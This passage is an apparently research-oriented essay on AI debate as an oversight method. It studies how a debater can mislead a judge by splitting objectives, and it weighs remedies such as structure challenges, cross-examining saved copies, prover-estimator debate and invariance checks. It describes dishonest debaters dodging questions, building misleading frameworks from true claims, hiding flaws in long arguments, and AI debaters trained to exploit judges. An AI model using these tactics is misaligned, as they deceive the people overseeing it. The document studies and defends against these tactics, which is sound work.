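The break-even question could also anchor the judge to the figure it mentions, 0.32 million euros. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi. Those who had first read that it was longer than 200 miles guessed about 700 miles on average, and those who had read that it was shorter than 20,000 miles guessed about 10,000. It would be safer for the judge to state a price before anyone reveals the break-even figure.

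Baron describes two other ways to get more consistent answers. One is to have people choose both amounts themselves, for example by naming a sum of money and an area of wetland that matter equally to them. This made answers more sensitive to quantity in an earlier experiment by Baron and Greene. The other is to show people where their answers conflict and let them resolve the conflict. When Baron and colleagues tried this with judgements about health, the participants didn't seriously object, and their answers to different ways of asking agreed more often afterwards. A flood judge who had priced 10 hectares and 50 hectares inconsistently could resolve the conflict in the same way before the debate.

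### Prices from AI judges

AI judges may need more help than a stated range. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found that changing the number of points on a rating scale moved five models' scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. The change also moved 18% of texts into a different category, such as from "moderately toxic" to "extremely toxic". Detailed rubrics didn't help, and more reasoning helped only slightly. Calculating scores from euros, injuries and hectares avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to choose a point on a scale.

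The calculation still needs prices, and an AI model's prices can be very unstable. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured the minimum amount of money models would accept in return for an inconvenience to the user. Llama's minimum was between 1 and 10 euros, but it rose to at least 1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the minimum for several of them. Reusens and colleagues found that the prices implied by models' hotel choices depended heavily on what the prompt said about the guest.

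Recording an AI judge's own prices would therefore stop a debater from exploiting the range, but the wording of the debate could still change the prices. For the flood plans, it would be better to get the prices from the people whose town and money are at stake and have the AI judge apply them.

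## Should the opposing debater be allowed to challenge the list of objectives?

The defences so far rely on decisions the judge makes before the debate, such as which objectives count and what each one is worth. The judge will sometimes get these wrong, and a judge who hadn't thought of fish needs some way to add them. Another option is to leave the list open and let the opposing debater object to it. A structure challenge is an objection to the list or its ranges rather than to a fact.

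The opposing debater has a strong reason to challenge the list. If Plan B's debater splits the wetland into three items and the verdict moves to Plan B, Plan A's debater loses. An AI debater is also more likely than the judge to notice the split.

### True claims in a misleading framework

Researchers at OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people playing every part. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the problems and the rules the researchers added in response. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one with any argument that might work. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that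 the puzzles would be hard for them.

The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates weren't that reliable, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also break the question down in the wrong way and then support that breakdown with claims that were each true. The honest debater then had no false claim to refute, and spent the debate attacking their opponent's account instead of presenting their own.

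Plan B's debater could do the same by opening with "a good plan protects the town's people, its birds, its fish, its water and its money". Plan B is better on four of the five, so Plan A's debater has to concede four points if they answer point by point. Their best reply is that the list counts the wetland three times, but a judge who has already accepted the list may think they are trying to change the subject.

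A debater who challenges a list of objectives has to appeal to the judge's own priorities, because the list is misleading only relative to what the judge wants. This differs from the physics comparison, where a puzzle about an ice cube has a right answer and a framework that leads away from it is wrong.

### Who should speak first?

The OpenAI team's remedy was to have both debaters present their answers and supporting claims at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then object to each other's claims, also at the same time. In the flood debate, the judge would get two lists, one with a single line for the wetland and one with three. The judge could easily spot the split but still wouldn't know which list to use. Merging the lists would also reward whichever debater had brought the longer one.

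Experiments have produced conflicting results on which speaker has the advantage when debaters take turns. Carro and colleagues ran debates on 145 subjective questions in two formats, with four AI models as debaters and a fifth as the judge. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying in each round, and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

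Speaking order may not explain all of this. The first speaker also chose its side, after reading a description of a judge whose views the researchers had designed to clash with the model's own. Models often switched from their own view to the side this judge would like. But the actual judge had no such views and was told to be objective. The study found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs, so many first speakers had probably chosen the side that was harder for them to argue.

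In the debates with detective stories, by contrast, the truthful side did better when it spoke first, although the order never varied within a story. It is therefore unclear whether a debater who wants to split an objective should go first, to set the framework, or second, to have the last word. Simultaneous turns take away both advantages. The judge still has to read one side before the other, so Carro and colleagues showed each simultaneous debate to the judge in both orders and averaged the results.

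### Objecting to the structure

The OpenAI team also replaced free-form speeches with a stricter format. Each debater lists claims supporting an answer, the opponent may object to them, and the next round deals with a single objection. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to steer attention away from a weak point.

But this format fails when every claim is true and only the overall impression is false, because the honest debater has no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round the question of which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. The honest debater can concede all the claims and continue the debate on that question.

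Plan A's debater could use the challenge to grant that Plan B is better for people, birds, fish and water, and then argue that these advantages aren't worth 20 million euros. Agreeing on the claims narrows a dispute in physics, but it hardly narrows the flood debate, because once everyone agrees on the facts, the added question is just the original one. The judge also answers it while looking at five items instead of three, so the bias from the split remains. To be useful, the challenge has to be more specific, such as "these three items now have more weight than the wetland had before".

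### Cross-examining a saved copy

Ambiguity was another problem. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The true number is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If someone questions the count of three, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If someone questions the count of two, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds fine by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means.

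Barnes and Christiano's solution was to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since then and so can't adjust its answers to suit whichever claim is under attack. If its answers conflict with what the debater says later, the opponent can quote both to the judge. Nobody can copy a person, so for human debaters the team suggested questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

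Double-counted objectives are much like the double-counted prime. Suppose Plan B's debater lists birds, fish and water quality. Plan A's debater can ask the saved copy whether water quality matters for any reason other than the birds and fish. If the answer is no, the third item adds nothing. If the answer is that the wetland also cleans the town's drinking water, the debaters can argue about whether that is true. Without the saved copy, Plan B's debater could say water quality matters for drinking water when the judge sets the weights, then say it matters for fish when asked for evidence.

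However, splitting an objective can mislead the judge even when the parts are unambiguous and don't overlap. Birds, fish and water quality could be three distinct benefits that together make up the whole value of the wetland, and the judge could still give them too much weight. Cross-examination can't expose this kind of split as it can double counting, because Plan B's debater would answer every question consistently and honestly.

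A smaller rule from the same work would help with overlapping objectives. For ambiguous puzzles, the team let debaters ask questions of a "question-definer", who explained what the puzzle meant without seeing the debate. In the flood debate, someone has to say whether the value the judge put on the wetland already included fish. If the judge is an AI model, a copy saved before the debate could answer that, though nobody appears to have tried it.

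The other rule requires debaters' answers to take earlier answers into account. Barnes and Christiano introduced it for probabilities that depend on each other, but it also works for prices. After pricing the birds, the judge would say how much saving the fish is worth, given that the birds are already safe.

### Paying to continue

A debater who can choose the topic of the next round can also waste the debate by raising the same question repeatedly. Barnes and Christiano discourage this by deducting a small part of a debater's score in exchange for the choice. After each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the deduction to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses where it continues, and if both would, the choice goes to one of them at random.

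Suppose a win is worth one point and a debater gives up 0.05 points for each round spent contesting the list. Plan A's debater then gains from such a round only if it raises their chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. Repeating the objection five times would lose them a quarter of a point. The drawback is that small distortions go unchallenged. If a split raises Plan B's chance of winning by only 4 percentage points, Plan A's debater would lose more by contesting it than they could gain.

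Plan A's debater also has to take a score penalty to expose a split that Plan B's debater made without one. Reversing the penalty when a challenge succeeds would fix this, but it would make the debaters' scores depend even more on the judge ruling correctly.

The team mostly looked for failures in its own debates and changed the rules to fix them. This is a good way to find problems, but without controlled comparisons it doesn't show how much each rule helps.

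### When nobody can find the flaw

One remaining problem was that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any, and splits this denial into the claims that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again.

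An honest argument can be just as long, and the dishonest debater can claim that it too contains a hidden mistake. The two situations look much the same to the judge. The team found that it could construct long arguments with hidden mistakes for all the physics questions it was studying.

A list of 40 overlapping benefits could cause the same trouble in the flood debate, since Plan A's debater may be sure that it counts something twice but unable to show where. But the judge's price for the whole wetland can serve as the quick test. With $k = 0.3$, the weights on the five-item list value the wetland at about 16 million euros. If the judge would pay only 10 million for all 50 hectares, the list gives the wetland too much weight, and nobody has to identify the item responsible.

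### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on whether it is right and on the size of the estimator's error.

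Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate for it is only slightly off, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover much.

A drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. The prover can be sure of winning with a true claim only if its argument is stable. Stability means that when the chance of error in each sub-claim is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that the overall conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed limit. The first version of this work, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects it by defining stability in terms of each sub-claim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.

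### Challenging an argument for being too sensitive

Four of the same authors then turned stability into something a debater can challenge directly. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the example of Alice, an AI system that has carried out a social-science project. She says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Bob, another AI system, looks for flaws. The debate runs as follows:

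1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, here one for each paper, and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone accepted at the start, here a majority vote, combines her answers. If the result doesn't match her original claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than a fixed limit $\rho$ allows, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice defends it in the next round by dividing it further.
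4. After $d$ rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each sensitive block $B$ a number $x_B$ of at least zero, so that the numbers of all the blocks containing any one sub-claim add up to no more than 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total that this allows:

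$$\max \sum_{B} x_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \ni i} x_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every sub-claim } i$$

Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. If any one of the 50 is wrong, she is left with 49 and loses the majority, so each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks don't overlap, so each can have the number 1, and the total is 50. The total can't be higher, because every sensitive block contains at least one of the 50.

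Now suppose she says that two-thirds of the papers support her. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers would have to switch sides, which is a quarter of the ones she relies on. The fractional block sensitivity is then 4. (With exactly 66 of 99 papers, 17 would have to switch, and the figure is 66/17, or about 3.9.)

This number also determines how likely Bob is to catch a false claim. If two-thirds of the papers supposedly support Alice but there is really no majority, at least a quarter of those supporting answers must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by checking a single answer at random. In the 50-of-99 case, there might be only one false answer, so his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. With a limit of 4, he could reject that argument as too sensitive without searching for the false answer.

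For other rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a number $c_i$ of at least zero, so that the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the overall total is as small as possible. That smallest total always equals the fractional block sensitivity, and Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its $c_i$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their numbers add up to at least 1 and the total is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. The same holds in each round, which gives the guarantee:

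$$P(\text{Alice loses} \mid \text{her original claim is false}) \ge \rho^{-d}$$

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a single debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. Running the debate 200 times would raise the chance of catching it at least once to about 96%. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the whole argument would mean judging 970,299 of them.

If Alice's claim is true and she can find a sufficiently stable argument for it, she always wins by arguing honestly. This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but not to how they reach them, needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgements, so no such protocol can do much better than this one.

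Bob's sensitivity check is a structure challenge, because he can win without showing that anything Alice said is false. He also doesn't have to know where the flaw is, so Alice can no longer protect herself with a long and confusing argument.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover disputed weights

Suppose Alice argues for Plan B and the rule is to choose the plan that is better on more objectives. She lists injuries, birds, fish, water quality and cost, and says Plan B is better on the first four. Two of those four answers would have to be wrong to overturn her majority, so the fractional block sensitivity is 2. Her argument is therefore less sensitive than the two-thirds majority, and it passes Bob's check. He then picks a sub-claim at random, finds her answer is correct, and loses.

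The check wouldn't detect the split, because the original list of three objectives also has a sensitivity of 2. If Alice divided the wetland into 11 parts, the sensitivity would still be 2. The protocol measures how much the conclusion depends on the answers to the sub-claims, but in the flood debate all those answers are correct and the conclusion depends on the weights.

The proof needs a rule that always gives the right conclusion when the answers to the sub-claims are right. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on a simple rule in advance and that a human can easily verify whether a decomposition fits it. That is reasonable when most of the literature would settle the question. For the flood plans, the same five true answers favour Plan A if cost has a weight of 0.588 and Plan B if it has a weight of 0.472. The theory does not determine which rule is right. Buhl and colleagues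 avoid this problem by leaving value judgements out of their safety case.

A judge who has recorded prices for injuries and wetland has already supplied a rule, so the debaters can argue about facts, and a protocol like this one could help settle them. The protocol works with true-or-false claims, so they would have to debate statements such as "Plan B's advantages are worth less than 20 million euros". The guarantee doesn't apply if the judge can't give prices or changes them during the debate.

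### How school debaters argue about criteria

Human debaters have long argued over what should count. Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format popular in American high schools, deals with questions of value, such as whether the public's right to know matters more than privacy. Each debater proposes a value, such as morality or democracy, and a criterion for measuring it. *Start Here*, a teaching guide from the National Speech & Debate Association, explains that a judge will pay more attention to lost privacy if the criterion is "protecting individual rights", and will care more about the overall benefits of an informed public if it is "promoting social welfare".

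Halvorson and Koshy (2013), in *Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, teach students to settle disagreements about the criterion first, because until then nobody can tell which arguments matter. They compare such a disagreement to coaches disputing whether the sport is basketball, where the higher score wins, or golf, where the lower score wins. They also tell students to challenge whether a criterion is appropriate, not whether the opponent can meet it. Following this advice, Plan A's debater would object that the wetland appears three times in the list, but would not deny that Plan B protects fish.

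Their test of fairness is whether both sides can achieve the value. A basketball coach choosing between tall players and fast ones shouldn't use "height" as the standard, because the tall players would always win. This test rules out some rigged lists, but it wouldn't rule out splitting one objective into several. Either kind of flood plan could protect birds, fish or water quality, so each item is fair by itself, and the problem is the number of items.

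The same textbook shows how debaters can exploit an open choice of criteria. It advises students to spend a lot of time on the criterion because it will decide most of their rounds. It also suggests starting with the arguments they like and building the value and criterion from those. An AI debater trained to win could easily learn to do the same by working out which objectives favour its plan and then presenting them as what any sensible town would want.

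According to the National Speech & Debate Association, judges generally vote for the debater who does best under the "winning criterion", so the debater who argues better about the standard gets to set it. That makes sense in a contest of argument, but in AI debate the judge is supposed to decide by their own priorities. A debater should be able to remind the judge of those priorities or show that the judge has overlooked something, but not to replace them by arguing well.

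### Retaliation and endless argument

Plan A's debater might prefer to retaliate with a split of their own rather than challenge the list. A challenge takes up a turn and the judge may reject it, while splitting cost into construction, maintenance and land purchase is easy and, at $k = 0.3$, wins the debate. Plan B's debater can then answer with another split, and the list grows until it reflects the debaters' persistence more than the judge's priorities. Penalizing challenges makes this worse if splits carry no penalty. To discourage retaliation, the rules would have to penalize splits too, or require the parts to share the original objective's weight so that nobody gains by splitting.

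A debater could also challenge every new objective, including the ones that should count. When Plan B's debater proposes the young fish as an objective, Plan A's debater can call it another empty split. A judge who is tired of such arguments might dismiss both.

Arguments about criteria also have no natural end. Halvorson and Koshy acknowledge that questioning assumptions can become an infinite regress, since every reply has its own assumptions. If the debaters disagree about whether fish belong on the list, they may next disagree about how to decide what belongs there. School debates end because time runs out. The debater who speaks first also speaks last, but each side gets 13 minutes of speeches in total. The second debater can't use their final speech to answer points they left unanswered earlier.

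AI debate could use similar deadlines. One sensible rule would bar anyone from adding an objective or changing a range in the last round, when the opponent cannot challenge it.

### A second chance to persuade the judge

The most serious objection is that the same judge has to rule on the challenge. A judge who gives too much weight to a vivid list may also accept a vivid defence of it. Rhetoric already sways people who judge AI debates, and a round on whether fish deserve a separate item gives Plan B's debater more time to talk about them.

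The risk is smaller if a challenge has to raise a narrow question:

- Does one item cover something that another item already covers?
- Do the parts now have more weight in total than the whole objective had?
- Has a range changed while the weight stayed the same?
- Has a new fact changed what the judge would pay for the whole objective?

The first is a question about meaning, which a saved copy helps the judge answer. A judge who has recorded the earlier weights and ranges can settle the second and third by arithmetic. Only the last requires the judge to reconsider how much something matters, and it ties any change to a fact that the opponent can dispute, so "Isn't nature more important than money?" wouldn't qualify.

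Challenges don't need a perfect judge to be worthwhile. Consider only the splits that would change the verdict to Plan B. As before, accepting an empty split costs the judge 6 million euros, and rejecting a real discovery, such as the young fish, costs 4 million. Suppose the opponent challenges every split and the judge rules correctly with probability $a$, whichever kind it is. If a share $s$ of the splits are empty, challenges change the average outcome, compared with accepting every split, by

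$$6sa - 4(1-s)(1-a)$$

million euros. Fixing the weights in advance blocks every split, good or bad, and changes the average outcome by $6s - 4(1-s)$. Comparing the two gives the range in which challenges are the best of the three options:

| Judge rules correctly | Challenges beat accepting every split if the empty share is | Challenges beat fixed weights if the empty share is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 40% | below 40% |
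| 60% | above 31% | below 50% |
| 80% | above 14% | below 73% |

A judge who guesses gains nothing from challenges, because one of the simpler rules is always at least as good. At 80% accuracy, challenges are the best option unless empty splits are rare or very common. These figures don't account for the extra rounds or any effect on how often debaters try to split. If debaters expected most empty splits to fail, they might make fewer of them, which would favour challenges further.

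Nobody has measured how accurately human or AI judges rule on structure challenges. Debaters trained to exploit the judge would probably raise the share of empty splits. If that share passed 73%, even a judge who was right 80% of the time would do better with fixed weights.

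## Should a verdict have to survive other ways of dividing the objectives?

A structure challenge only helps if the opponent raises it and the judge rules on it correctly, whereas an invariance check depends on neither. The judge compares the same two plans under several lists of objectives that divide the same concerns differently, and the verdict stands only if the same plan wins under every list. This avoids having to choose the best list, but someone must still decide which lists cover the same concerns.

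### When are two trees equivalent?

An objective's weight is by definition the sum of the weights directly below it in the tree, so Pöyhönen concludes that dividing an objective or regrouping the branches shouldn't change anyone's weights. Two trees are equivalent if they cover the same outcomes, count nothing twice and give every parent the sum of its children's weights.

Suppose someone divides objective $i$ into parts $ij$. In the additive model, the division is neutral if, for every possible plan $x$,

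$$w_i v_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}(x)$$

Each side is the amount the objective adds to the plan's overall score. If the two sides always match, replacing the objective with its parts doesn't change any plan's score, so a judge who states the true weights must reach the same verdict on both trees.

The equation also determines the parent's range, which must run from the worst outcome on all the parts to the best outcome on all of them. A plan with the best outcome on every part scores 1 on each part and on the parent, so the parts' weights must add up to the parent's. A plan with the worst outcome on every part must score 0 on the parent as well.

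In the split that got around the cap on the parent's weight, Plan A costs 30 million euros to build and 10 million to maintain, and Plan B costs 55 million and 5 million. The worst figures add up to 65 million and the best to 35 million. On that 30-million range, cost has a weight of 30/44, which divides into 25/44 for construction and 5/44 for maintenance. Plan A wins by 6/44 on either tree, which is still worth 6 million euros.

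Some divisions can't satisfy the equation, such as scoring a park and a pool separately for a house buyer who needs only one of them. Adding fish to a wetland price that covered only birds brings in a new outcome, so it isn't a neutral division either. If the verdict then changes, the change isn't evidence for or against bias.

### Running the check

The check has four steps:

1. Someone other than the debaters writes several equivalent trees.
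2. A separate judge, or a fresh copy of the AI judge, reads the debate with each tree and states weights for the items on it.
3. A program combines the weights with the agreed figures and calculates a verdict for each tree.
4. If the same plan wins on every tree, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge's answers don't yet support one.

With $k = 0.3$, the flood judge chooses plan A on the original list, plan B when the wetland is split into three parts, and plan A when both cost and wetland are split into three. Plan A wins on two of the three lists, but that majority depends on which lists are included in the check. Adding the list with 12 wetland items, which gives B, would tie the count.

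An AI model could write the value trees. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a model to divide a grading criterion into sub-criteria that together preserve its meaning, without near-duplicates or weights. The prompt also requires every sub-criterion to be a necessary part of the parent. That suits a pass-or-fail checklist, but birds, fish and water quality are benefits that add up, so the requirement would need rewording for a value tree.

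The judge has to start afresh each time because a judge who remembers giving the wetland 0.306 can divide that number by three. The answers then agree because of arithmetic, and the check tests nothing. Marttunen and colleagues mention that some students in Hämäläinen and Alaja's splitting experiment approached it in this way, as a calculation exercise aimed at minimising the bias.

Asking a model for several answers in one reply isn't a good substitute for asking fresh copies. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that such answers depend on one another, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. In one experiment, where models gave several estimates for probability problems with known solutions, also asking for a weight on each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using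 those weights instead of a simple average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from the more complicated request. The experiment tested probabilities, not priorities, but the result favours asking each copy for one simple thing.

Even fresh copies of a judge can disagree by chance. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges score some of the same texts three times. On news summaries, disagreement between runs ranged from near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose a judge weighing flood plans picks Plan A 80% of the time, whichever tree it sees. It would give the same verdict on three trees only 52% of the time, so the check would fail 48% of the time without any splitting bias. The judge therefore needs to see each tree more than once, so that differences between trees can be told apart from differences between runs.

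### When the judge is unsure of the weights

So far the judge has given exact weights. A judge might only be able to say that a hectare is worth somewhere between 0.15 and 0.30 million euros, and that avoiding an injury is worth between 1 and 3 million. Pan and colleagues propose a rule for this situation, which they call identified-first evaluation. Let $x_i$ be Plan A's score minus Plan B's on objective $i$, and let $W$ be the set of all weights the judge considers admissible. The rule uses the lowest and highest possible gap between the plans:

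$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Plan A wins if both numbers are positive, and Plan B wins if both are negative. Otherwise the judge gives no verdict. When the limits on the weights are linear, a computer finds each number by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

The same calculation works with prices. In the worst case for Plan A, its advantage is 20 − 2 × 3 − 50 × 0.30 = −1 million euros. In the best case it is 20 − 2 × 1 − 50 × 0.15 = 10.5 million. The signs differ, so there is no verdict. If the judge can lower the top price of a hectare from 0.30 to 0.25 million, the worst case becomes 1.5 million, and Plan A wins without anyone settling on an exact price.

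Pan and colleagues prove that, under the rule, narrowing the admissible weights can add verdicts but never reverse one. They also prove that no other rule can decide more cases without sometimes naming a winner that some admissible weighting would reject.

Decision analysts have worked this way for decades. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods that draw recommendations from incomplete information about weights and let people refine that information step by step. In the version Pöyhönen describes, people give intervals instead of single numbers, then narrow the intervals until one option comes out ahead.

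The identified-first rule doesn't replace the invariance check, because it takes the list of objectives as given. Suppose the flood judge confidently puts the weight of cost between 0.50 and 0.52 on the original list, excluding 0.50 itself. Plan A wins for every weight in that interval. A fresh copy of the judge, given the five-item list, puts the weight between 0.46 and 0.48, where Plan B always wins. Each answer passes the rule, but the verdicts contradict each other. A judge can also have the opposite problem, giving the same wide interval on every tree. Pooling the intervals from all the trees handles both problems. In this example, the pooled weight of cost would run from 0.46 to 0.52, and the judge would give no verdict.

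### How often do these verdicts match people's choices?

Pan and colleagues tested the rule without an AI judge, using human ratings from MultiPref, a collection of paired AI answers. Four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. The researchers used the strictest version of the rule, dominance, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

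With the rater's own scores, the winner by dominance contradicted that rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. With the average scores of the other three raters, it did so in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8%. The gap was similar with a single other rater's scores, so it came from raters seeing the answers differently, not from averaging.

If an invariance check gives each tree to a different person, one person may pick Plan A on the original list and another may pick Plan B on the five-item list because their priorities differ, and not because of the tree. Their scores for the flood plans would match, since these come from euros, injuries and hectares. Randomly assigning many people to each tree would separate the effect of the tree from differences between people, but it would only show how the tree affects the group. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed, a group average may not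 describe any of its members.

The second dataset, HUMAINE, contains people's comparisons of AI models on four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. Dominance decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. This settles any case where one model is better on three criteria and the other on one, because the three weights total at least 0.60 and the one is at most 0.40. It doesn't settle every case where one model is better on two criteria, the other is better on one, and they tie on the fourth, because the two weights could total only 0.40, which the one could match.

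The declared limits added 756 verdicts, which raised coverage to 80.5%. Among the added cases where the person had an overall preference, the verdict contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the cases decided by dominance. Both rates are low, but most questions worth debating fall in the group with the higher rate, because people don't need to debate priorities when one flood plan is cheaper, safer and better for the wetland.

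The researchers also tried limits that let safety count for as much as 0.55 of the total. These left open all 238 cases in which safety was the only criterion on the losing side, and the error rate over all verdicts fell from 0.97% to 0.92%. A town could allow injuries a similarly large share of the total if it didn't want gains on other objectives to outweigh them too easily.

But a debater can easily exploit limits on individual items by splitting an item. Suppose the flood judge accepts any weights in which no item counts more than three times as much as another. On the original list, the weight of cost can lie anywhere from 1/7 to 3/5, which is too wide a range to give a verdict. Once Plan B's debater splits the wetland into three, cost can have at most 3/7, so Plan B wins under every weighting the judge accepts and the verdict looks certain. Limits on how much the whole wetland is worth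 don't have this weakness, because they stay the same however many parts it is split into.

### Can two trees correct the bias?

If the judge's answers differ between trees in a predictable way, it may be possible to work out the true weights from the difference. In the anchoring formula, the flood judge's two answers about cost are

$$0.512 = (1-k)\,w + \frac{k}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.472 = (1-k)\,w + \frac{k}{5}$$

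where $w$ is the true weight. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.040 = $k$ × 2/15, so $k$ = 0.3. Putting that back into either equation gives $w$ = 0.588. The judge hasn't had to name a single price.

Jacobi and Hobbs did something similar with real people in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Employees of an electric utility each weighted environmental and economic objectives for expanding the power system twice, once on a flat list and once branch by branch. In their model, people anchor on equal weights within each group of items they see, so the two methods bias the same person's weights differently. Jacobi and Hobbs used the difference to estimate corrected weights, then examined how the ranking of the options changed and how much value would be lost by using the uncorrected weights. But those losses are real only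 if the corrected weights are closer to what the employees wanted, which nobody could observe directly.

The correction is sensitive to small errors. If the flood judge answers 0.50 and 0.48 instead of 0.512 and 0.472, $k$ comes out as 0.15 and the true weight of cost as 0.53. If the judge answers 0.52 and 0.46, $k$ comes out as 0.45 and the weight as 0.67. Plan A wins either way, but an error of about a hundredth in each answer moved the estimated weight by up to eight hundredths.

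Two answers can always fit a formula with two unknowns, so a third is necessary to test it. With both cost and wetland in three parts, the formula predicts a weight of 0.540 for cost, which matches the flood judge's answer because the example uses the formula throughout. Real people may not match. Two judges who only report rankings, like the ones in Pöyhönen's explanation of the splitting bias, show what can go wrong:

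- With even steps between items, the weight of cost falls from 0.50 on the original list to 0.33 on the five-item list. That implies a $k$ of 1.25, although $k$ can't exceed 1.
- With doubled steps, the weight of cost falls from 0.57 to 0.52, which implies a $k$ of 0.41. But the same judge's weight for the wetland also falls, which implies a $k$ of −0.22.

In both cases, we can tell from the answers alone that the formula doesn't describe the judge. Calculating $k$ separately for each objective is therefore an easy test to run before correcting anything.

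Using a value of $k$ estimated from other people is even riskier. In the data that Pöyhönen reports, the group's average weights imply a $k$ of 0.66, but the nearly consistent member's weights imply a $k$ of only 0.12. Correcting this person's weight of 0.77 with the group's $k$ would produce a weight of 1.29, which is impossible.

A less ambitious approach avoids estimating $k$ at all. If Plan A is best on some items and Plan B on all the others, and $a$ is the share of items that favour Plan A, the formula implies

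$$\text{stated gap} = (1-k) \times \text{true gap} + k\,(2a - 1)$$

When half the items favour each plan, the last term is zero. Anchoring then shrinks the gap between the plans but can't reverse it, as long as $k$ is below 1. In the flood example, if cost is divided into construction and land purchase and Plan A is cheaper on both, each plan has two items in its favour. The weight of cost is then 0.562, and Plan A wins.

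*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) builds on the same idea of arranging questions so that the biases in the answers offset one another. This works only for anticipated biases. Construction might account for 19 million euros of Plan A's saving and land purchase for 1 million. If a judge then ranked the four items and spaced their points evenly, construction would get 40 points, wetland 30, injuries 20 and land 10, and the plans would tie.

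### Can a losing debater force a tie?

If a check blocks doubtful verdicts, the losing debater can aim for a block instead of a win. Plan B's debater only has to get the five-item list into the check, so that the verdicts disagree. If a blocked verdict gives each debater half a point, a debater with a one-in-five chance of winning can more than double its expected score this way.

The check can fail even when the decision isn't close. At $k = 0.3$, a very long list of wetland items can push the weight of cost down to almost 70% of its true value. The check can then fail even if Plan B costs nearly 75 million euros, at which point Plan A is better by nearly 21 million. Plan A's debater, who is winning, has the opposite incentive and would propose trees so similar to the original that the check could hardly fail.

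The simplest protection is to keep both debaters from choosing the trees. A neutral author can write them from the question before the debate and limit the number of parts. Neutrality is hard to guarantee, because Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that there is no established systematic method for building a tree. Picking a few trees at random from a larger prepared set would at least make it harder for debaters to prepare arguments for a particular one.

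If a debater may propose a tree, the author could add items favouring the other plan until each plan has the same number. Under the anchoring formula, no balanced list can reverse the verdict, however long it is, so an odd tree would no longer force a tie. The author would need to know which plan each item favours, and would have to balance the list after seeing the proposal. The rules can also remove the reward for forcing a failed check, by having the failure lead to a further question to the judge. The debater would then gain only if the judge's answer favoured its plan.

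### Stable and wrong

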